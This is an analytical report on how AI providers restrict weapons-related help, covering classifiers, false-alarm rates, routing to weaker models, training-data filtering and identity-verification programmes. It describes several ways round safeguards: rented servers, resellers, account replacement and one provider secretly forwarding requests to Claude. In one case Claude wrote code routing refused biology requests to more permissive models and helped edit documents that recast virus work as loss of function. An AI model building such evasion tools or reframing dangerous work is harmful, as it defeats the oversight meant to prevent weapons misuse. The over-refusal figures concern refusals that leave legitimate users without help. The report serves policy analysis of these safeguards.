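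Biologists probably fare better than this in their everyday work, since some of the benign prompts are close to the boundary. The jump is encouraging because it suggests that a provider can reduce false alarms within weeks, but it also means that the limits can change without warning. SecureBio had already found that the same model could respond differently to the same prompts on different days. A drone company that relied on a coding assistant could find it unusable halfway through a project, then usable again a month later.

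### Why nuclear weapons are an easier case

In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, built a classifier for conversations about nuclear technology. NNSA staff had spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. According to Anthropic, the agency then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish weapons development from discussions of energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic built the classifier from this list and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts.

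The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled the other 5.2% of weapons queries benign, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*.

Zero false positives in this test is weak evidence of a low false-positive rate in real traffic. Anthropic reports that 96.2% of all labels were correct. Every error was a missed weapons query, and the classifier missed 5.2% of harmful prompts, so about 73% of the test prompts were harmful (0.038 / 0.052). If there were 400 prompts, only about 108 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 2.7% of harmless prompts would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 108 right, and that error rate would be disastrous in real traffic.

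The classifier raised some false alarms in live use. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations in which people were only discussing those events. Another of Anthropic's tools, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and didn't know that it was running.

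The NNSA could help because governments have kept the details of nuclear weapon design secret for decades. A single agency holds much of that knowledge and can tell a company what to look for. No agency has similar control over guidance engineering, since most of it is in textbooks and free autopilots. The nearest official list is probably the missile regime's annex, but it describes products rather than the kinds of conversation a company would look for.

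Civilian demand is an even bigger difference. A reactor engineer or a radiologist almost never needs to know how to design a bomb, so refusing to explain it does them little harm. A delivery company, however, needs much the same flight code as a weapons builder. Context also helps less with flight code. A few more messages can show that someone is talking about the news, but seeing more of a flight-control project's files may not reveal whether it is for a weapon.

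The higher stakes also make false alarms easier to justify for nuclear weapons than for small drones.

### Leaving sensitive work to weaker models

A provider can also put strict limits on its best models and looser ones on models that are too weak to help much with weapons design. When Anthropic added stronger filters to Sonnet 4.5, it advised developers to have their software automatically retry blocked requests on the older Sonnet 4. Users whose harmless requests were blocked would then still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

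Anthropic's threat report describes a case in which this kind of restriction affected someone it was meant for. In May 2026 the company discovered that a researcher was using Claude to plan experiments on how highly dangerous bird flu viruses adapt to mammals. The researcher was in a region where Anthropic doesn't offer its services and had reached Claude through rented US servers. Understanding this adaptation could help scientists recognise a natural pandemic strain early, but could also help someone create a pandemic strain.

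The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic attributes the use of these models to the classifiers that block such work on its stronger ones. It estimates that Claude provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less help than a stronger model would have given.

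That explanation is plausible, because when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, the researcher moved to another weak model even though much better ones were available. Price could also have been a reason. Either way, the restriction limited the help but didn't stop the research, which was at an early stage and apparently backed by a real laboratory.

The method worked because neither model could do expert-level biology. It would work less well for drone software, because even Sonnet 5, the weakest Claude model in the red team's drone tests, was good at dropping loads on a stationary target. If a provider blocked a request for that kind of software on Opus 5 and let Sonnet 5 handle it, the user would lose very little. Cheap models also improve every year, so a provider would have to keep checking which ones were still weak enough to take the blocked requests.

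### Removing knowledge in training

A developer can try to keep a model from learning something dangerous by filtering the relevant material out of its training data. This is especially attractive for open-weight models, because people who run a model on their own computers can often remove any classifier that came with it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) assesses this method on models that work with proteins. It found that filtering weakened the targeted ability without much damage to others. But the effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, in which someone trains a finished model further on data they choose. The institute notes that undoing data filtering often takes much more computing power than undoing protections added after training. Filtering can therefore make misuse harder even when it can't prevent it.

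For guidance software, it is hard to know what to filter out. The same mathematics keeps missiles, ferries and weather satellites on course, and a model that had never learned it would be useless to the engineers of all three. Removing only the texts that discuss weapons would probably achieve little, because a model that is good at control engineering in general can apply that skill to a weapon. Much of the difference between the models in the drone tests came from skill in writing and fixing programs, which no developer of a coding assistant would want to remove.

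### Is a general restriction worth it?

Refusing a kind of help to everyone makes sense only if that help matters to weapons builders. Help with control software probably matters most to groups like the one in northern Yemen and least to states.

The help must also be hard to get elsewhere, and no provider can restrict an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A biologist's blog post, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), shows how easily a user can switch models. The biologist and a colleague asked several models how saponin, a plant compound, helps to remove human cells from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models answered. The colleague, an expert on the subject, scored the best open-weight answers at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%.

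The test was a single question, and the same person wrote it and graded the answers, so the results aren't a ranking of the models. But if an honest scientist can replace a refused answer for a few dollars or less, a dishonest one can too. The counterargument is that open-weight models still lag on the harder drone tasks, so for now a refusal hinders a weapons builder somewhat. Anthropic itself calls open-weight models a "reality check" on how much safety anyone can achieve by restricting only proprietary models.

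Driving people to other models also means the provider can no longer see what they are doing. Anthropic found the Yemen group because the group was using Claude. If the new classifiers had blocked everything from the start, the group might have moved to a model on its own computers, and nobody outside would have learned about the project. A provider can't justify helping to build missiles in order to watch the people building them, but it can investigate blocked requests before the user moves on.

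How much honest users lose depends on how broad the restriction is. Clearing users for access reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. Anthropic warns security professionals that its safeguards may block permitted work even for those with approved access while it refines them. A small robotics firm without a compliance department would probably lose more than a large defence company, which can negotiate an exception or train its own model.

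### Where to draw the line

A provider could restrict particular functions, such as object tracking and timed release. It could instead restrict software for machines above a performance limit, such as the missile regime's range and payload thresholds. Or it could restrict only software that connects a machine to a munition, including anything that arms or detonates a warhead. The table applies each rule to four civilian machines and two weapons.

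| Machine | Restrict tracking and release | Restrict by missile thresholds | Restrict munition software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that films a cyclist | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Drone that parachutes medicine to a clinic | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Rocket that launches satellites | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Robot that lays charges to destroy landmines | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
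| Small drone that flies into a vehicle | Tracking blocked | Allowed | Only warhead software blocked |
| Missile with a range of 2,000 km | Allowed | Blocked | Only warhead software blocked |

Each rule blocks at least one civilian machine and leaves at least one weapon largely unaffected. Applying all three would interfere with both weapons but also block all four civilian machines.

Restricting munition software harms civilians least, since few need it and those who do, such as mine-clearing organisations, are fairly easy to identify. It also does the least to stop a weapon, because most of the difficult programming is in getting the machine to its target, and a group that can make a warhead probably doesn't need much help to detonate it.

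Restricting tracking would do more to hinder small attack drones, but it would also hinder film crews and rescue teams. A narrower rule would cover only software that steers a machine into the object it is following. Camera drones keep their distance and delivery drones hover or release their load, so neither would need such software. But a weapons builder could still get all the tracking software up to the final approach. The rule would also need an exception for spacecraft docking, in which one vehicle makes gentle contact with another.

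The restriction could also depend on consent. Anthropic's policy forbids tracking people or their property without their agreement, which would allow the cyclist's film and rule out a stalker's drone. This is a sensible rule for users, but a classifier can't enforce it from the code, because the program is the same whether or not the cyclist agreed.

Anthropic's approach to hacking suggests a way to combine these lines. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* distinguishes high-risk security work from activities that are "almost always used maliciously", such as writing ransomware. Anthropic blocks the latter by default, and users can't get the block lifted through the ordinary application process.

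For control software, a provider could most tightly restrict code that arms a warhead, steers a drone into a vehicle or classifies people as targets. It could keep basic stabilisation and flight along a preset route open to everyone, since free autopilots already provide both. That leaves tracking, timed release and flight without satellite navigation, which are valuable to weapons builders and to many civilian companies.

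Biology has a similar middle ground, which Anthropic's classifiers have not resolved. In another case from the threat report, a user had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the project was about weakening a virus. Anthropic points out that the same knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or enhance the virus's defences against the immune system.

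Anthropic concludes from its cases involving toxins that a classifier in such areas "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". The company wants to offer its most advanced biological help only to verified users. Its usage policy mentions verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but none for engineers who build drones.

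## Checking who the user is

An identity check would let a legitimate drone company prove what it does if a classifier keeps blocking it. The provider refuses a sensitive kind of help by default, then unlocks it for users whose identity and work it has verified. In the river flight case, a verified rescue team would get its route, but a stranger who sent the same words would not. The classifier would only have to detect requests for flight planning, which is much easier than detecting smugglers.

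Exporters have long used end-user certificates for a similar purpose. OpenAI requires its verified cybersecurity customers to make a promise much like the one buyers make in these certificates: they may not resell access or build it into products for others. A provider can also monitor how a customer uses the model and cut off access later, whereas an exporter cannot take back a magnetometer that has reached Moscow. But a login is easier to pass to someone in another country than physical equipment is.

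Both kinds of check can fail if the facts change after approval. The Moscow procurement manager had Claude draft a letter changing the recipient of an order that the manager said had already shipped. Even a careful check of the original recipient by the supplier would not have covered the new one. A provider has the same problem when a verified engineering firm takes on a new client.

### The argument for access controls

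*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) begins with a question about which features of a virus's surface are recognised by human antibodies. A vaccine developer needs the answer, and so does someone who wants a virus to escape immunity. Both would ask in the same words, and any explanation they gave could be invented. An identity document or a government certificate is harder to fake.

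Under Wybitul's proposal, experts sort the knowledge in a field by risk and choose a check for each category. In the paper's example, anyone can learn basic pathogen biology, common gene-editing protocols require proof of identity, and a question about surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. A classifier identifies the category while the model answers, and the system looks up whether the user has the right credential. If not, it refuses and tells the user which check they need to pass.

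Verification should help honest users whom providers now refuse, without taking an option from anyone else, if providers ask for it only where they would otherwise have refused. But a provider with a verification programme may feel less pressure to correct false alarms for everyone else. That hasn't happened at Anthropic so far. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company's newer safeguards fire 85% less often on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine, even though it was setting up a programme for verified biologists at the same time.

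Stopping weapons builders is more burdensome, because the provider has to put help that is now freely available behind a check. Wybitul argues that this would make decomposition much harder, since a user would need credentials even for the harmless-looking pieces. To estimate the burden, Wybitul considers a crude system that requires verification for every question about pathogens. It would affect only 0.85% of queries, compared with the roughly 0.5% that an early classifier refused by mistake. That comparison is out of date, because Anthropic's newer classifiers refused just 0.05% of harmless queries. Verification is a smaller burden than a refusal, though, since users go through it once. Wybitul makes no such estimate for control software.

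Wybitul concedes that some harmful projects may consist entirely of parts that harmless work also needs. Much guidance code consists of such parts. A provider that required user verification for all of them would have to verify a large share of the robotics industry.

Credentials also fail to show what people intend to do. A biosafety certificate shows only that its holder can handle a dangerous virus safely. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's threat report worked in what the company calls a credible institutional context, and the application for smallpox-related research described access to high-containment laboratories. Both researchers might have qualified. Asking missile engineers for an aerospace degree would have the same flaw and would favour the applicants best able to use the help.

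### How the existing programmes work

OpenAI launched its cybersecurity programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who prove more about their work, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports. It now calls the programme Daybreak. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, which replaced a single level of access in October. Both companies have separate programmes for biology, and *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* gives the terms of OpenAI's.

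| Programme | Who can apply | What the provider checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID, business registration for organisations, a description of the work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also evidence of past security testing | Authorised break-in tests and the tools for them |
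| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | An in-depth review with the US government | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity, intended use and, for individuals, a hardware security key | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | The organisation, its abilities and its intended use | Fewer refusals on stronger models, and specialised cyber models |
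| OpenAI, biology | Organisations | Identity, affiliation and a purpose that fits the institution's mission | Approved life-science research on its main models |
| Anthropic, life sciences | Life-science professionals, starting with US organisations | Vetting developed with the US government | Mythos 5.1 with safeguards set for professional research |

Approved users often get the same model as everyone else, but with different safeguards. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to verified users. Anthropic forbids causing physical damage and any request with a stated malicious intent, even in its highest cybersecurity tier.

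Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm itself, such as a public credit to a testing firm for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a document from recent work. But Anthropic accepts an organisation's own statement about some internal controls, including background checks on staff.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. That is enough time to check a passport and a company number, but probably not to find out who a consultancy really works for. It partly addresses this problem by requiring separate approval for work on behalf of clients. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

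### The missing programme for engineers

No comparable programme appears to exist for aerospace, robotics or defence engineering. Anthropic's Specialized Access mentions flight operating systems, but it is for teams that test them for security holes, not for the engineers who write them. A small drone company blocked by a weapons classifier therefore has nowhere obvious to apply.

Providers could copy much from the cybersecurity programmes. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed blocking help with writing exploits for most users and unlocking it for authorised researchers. The paper says this requires a classifier that recognises the sensitive requests and a system that authenticates the researchers and monitors their use. Controls on help with flight software would need both too.

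Deciding what evidence to accept would be harder. Security researchers build public records by reporting vulnerabilities, and biologists usually belong to institutions with safety committees. An established drone maker could show its products, customers and aviation approvals, but a hobbyist who wants a drone to follow a bicycle may have only a passport.

Checking a passport would still make a ban harder to escape and give investigators a name if the drone later hurt someone, even though it wouldn't show why the hobbyist wanted tracking code. Wybitul puts the cost of basic identity verification at under $2 per user, so a provider could afford to require it for middle-ground work like tracking and timed release, and ask for stronger evidence only for work closer to a weapon.

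### Regional bans and resellers

Location is the crudest identity check. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, yet five of the six weapons cases in its threat report came from China and Russia. These cases show that determined users get past regional bans, but they don't prove the bans are useless, because nobody knows how many other users gave up.

Resellers are one reason an identity check can miss the actual user. They buy access where the provider allows it and sell it to people in places where it is prohibited. The account behind the smallpox-related grant application served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. If Anthropic had asked the account holder for identification, it would have learned who the reseller was but nothing about the virologist.

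Large operations can also replace accounts faster than a provider closes them. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it says the Chinese company Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities. Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts.

Some people may not know which model they are using. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed them Claude's answers. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. That customer apparently believed they were using Kimi, and so had no reason to hide from Anthropic.

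The virology platform from May 2026 is the clearest example of a ban that didn't last. It served dozens of life-science researchers, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that had carried the traffic, but the operator was back within days. Within weeks, it was developing the platform again through consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the researchers were still reaching Claude through other companies' services that kept no records.

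Claude wrote much of the code that diverted biology requests to more permissive models, because the developer presented it as a remedy for excessive refusals. Work on the virus continued, and Claude helped edit the resulting documents, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function rather than a gain.

In this case, restricting the capability worked better than excluding the user. Anthropic's classifier had blocked every exchange about the original grant application, whereas the account bans delayed the operator by a few days. Stronger verification would have made new identities harder to get, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the editing, since a provider is unlikely to demand credentials from everyone who wants help with writing.

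Anthropic also makes some users verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans those who fail. This spares most customers the inconvenience, but it misses users who don't look suspicious. Anthropic gives no figures for how many resellers it catches or how many honest travellers it locks out.

### Who may work on weapons

The same request to improve a missile's guidance may be routine work for a defence contractor and a crime for an armed group. An identity check can tell the two apart when the code alone can't. Contractors bound to secrecy would also no longer need a cover story, because their employer could register the account for defence work.

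Such a check would probably have exposed the user who posed as a supplier to the US defence sector while drafting a proposal for a Chinese manufacturer. Checking a company number and calling the firm would have been enough, unless the user had stolen a real firm's identity.

Legality doesn't settle whom a provider should approve, because governments disagree about what is legal. The researcher who planned strikes on Taiwan's air defences may well have broken no Chinese law. If a small team of freelancers in Ukraine asked for help with the same kind of drone swarm as the team in Russia, the code and the business would look much alike, and the provider would be choosing between the two armies.

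An AI provider could let its own government decide which armies get help. Anthropic already does this to some extent, since US officials help review its most sensitive cybersecurity applications. Officials know more about foreign arms companies than an AI company does, but involving them ties foreign customers' access to American policy, which can change abruptly, as it did in June 2026. If the provider decides alone, the choice rests with a private company. Either way, outsiders may never learn what was decided. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, notes that Anthropic's ban on weapons development may not bind government customers and that the company has no way to disclose the exceptions it grants.

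In early 2026, the US military demanded that AI companies permit what Anthropic quotes as "any lawful use", which showed that it wanted to make such decisions itself. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to loosen safeguards on unclassified military systems, according to Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on February 27 (ConductAtlas, 2026).

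Both sides knew who the customer was. Verification can establish that a request comes from an army, but the provider and the army still have to agree on what the army may do with the answer.

### What verification costs honest users

If weapons builders are rare, even an accurate check turns away many honest people for each weapons builder it stops. Suppose 10,000 engineers apply for access to tracking software and 20 of them are secretly building weapons. The check passes 95% of the honest applicants and 10% of the weapons builders. It stops 18 weapons builders and rejects 499 honest engineers, about 28 for each builder stopped. The other two builders pass and get help that the rejected engineers can't.

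Real programmes reject people for reasons that have little to do with risk. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher describes passing the identity check and still being told the account was ineligible. Anthropic had verified the same person instantly. OpenAI has also admitted that a technical fault in its verification led it to remove access from some individual users, who had to reapply with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, so a freelancer who depended on the tool could lose work without learning why.

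Hobbyists and students have more trouble qualifying than companies do. Individuals can't apply for the higher tiers at either provider. For Daybreak Blue, they must pay for a subscription, own an approved hardware key and be at least 18, so a 17-year-old in a robotics club wouldn't qualify.

Foreign researchers face other barriers. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and Anthropic initially gave Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations. Wybitul warns that some countries don't issue the certificates a provider might ask for, and suggests that staff review applicants from those countries by hand. Verification could also make it easier to exclude foreigners. If Anthropic had recorded every user's nationality, it could have obeyed the June 2026 order by cutting off only foreign users.

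Identity checks also reduce users' privacy. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals have to pass a government ID check, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. The provider can then link each question to a named person, and that record is as valuable to a thief or an authoritarian government as it is to an investigator. Anthropic also normally requires members of its cybersecurity programme to let it retain their data, although some organisations are exempt.

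The provider is developing an alternative in which business customers keep the records in cloud storage they control and, by default, their own staff do any human review. This would protect an honest firm's designs, but a firm with a secret weapons project would be reviewing itself, so the provider would have to rely on its automated checks.

### Insiders and stolen accounts

Identity checks can't stop misuse by people who are what they claim to be. An employee of a respectable drone company could use its approved account to help an armed group. A team like the Russia-based freelancers, whose work was mostly ordinary, might easily pass as robotics developers if it were in a country that Anthropic serves.

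OpenAI's biology terms address this by making the customer responsible for its staff. The organisation must have channels for reporting misconduct, review who has access, and name someone to watch for insider threats. It must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. These duties are sensible for a university or a drug company, but of little use if the managers are themselves involved in the weapons project, as they were in the Soviet Biopreparat programme.

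Outsiders can also steal a verified user's access. In one hacking case, criminals took a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic requires Defense Access members to replace such keys at least every seven days, which would have cut the criminals off within a week. From December 15, 2026, it will stop accepting long-lived keys in that tier.

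Verified users still need monitoring. Monitoring may even be more valuable for them than for the public, because the provider has removed some of the safeguards that would otherwise limit the damage from misuse. The provider also knows what it approved them to do, so a reviewer can compare their requests with the approved use and notice if, for example, a company verified for crop surveys starts asking how to hit a moving vehicle.

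### Sharing what providers find

When the virology platform began sending refused requests to other models, only the companies running those models could stop them. Anthropic shared its findings with the affected AI companies and with government authorities, but it hasn't said what they did with the information.

Companies can share each part of such information with those who can act on it. In the deceptive dating app case, Anthropic published the operators' web domains so that anyone could block them, but gave Apple and Google the details specific to their app stores. For a weapons project, a provider could send account details to its competitors and technical findings to government specialists, without publishing either.

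Verified identities would make the warnings that providers share with each other more useful, since a name is harder to replace than an email address. They would also make mistakes more damaging, because an innocent user on a shared list could lose access to every major coding assistant on one company's judgement. Providers could reduce this risk by sharing the evidence and leaving each recipient to investigate, and by telling users which company reported them whenever that wouldn't compromise an investigation.

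Governments can intercept a shipment of missile parts or arrest someone, while a provider can only close an account and improve its safeguards. Anthropic argues that AI companies will increasingly see threats that governments don't, partly because researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets". One researcher, for example, used Claude to write quarterly progress reports on toxins for a national research programme.

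Some honest foreign engineers will choose an open-weight model if verification means giving an American company both their names and their confidential plans. Anthropic withheld the scientists' institutions and countries from its public report because it didn't claim they had bad intentions and feared that identifying them could expose them to harm. It doesn't say whether it also withheld those details from the authorities.
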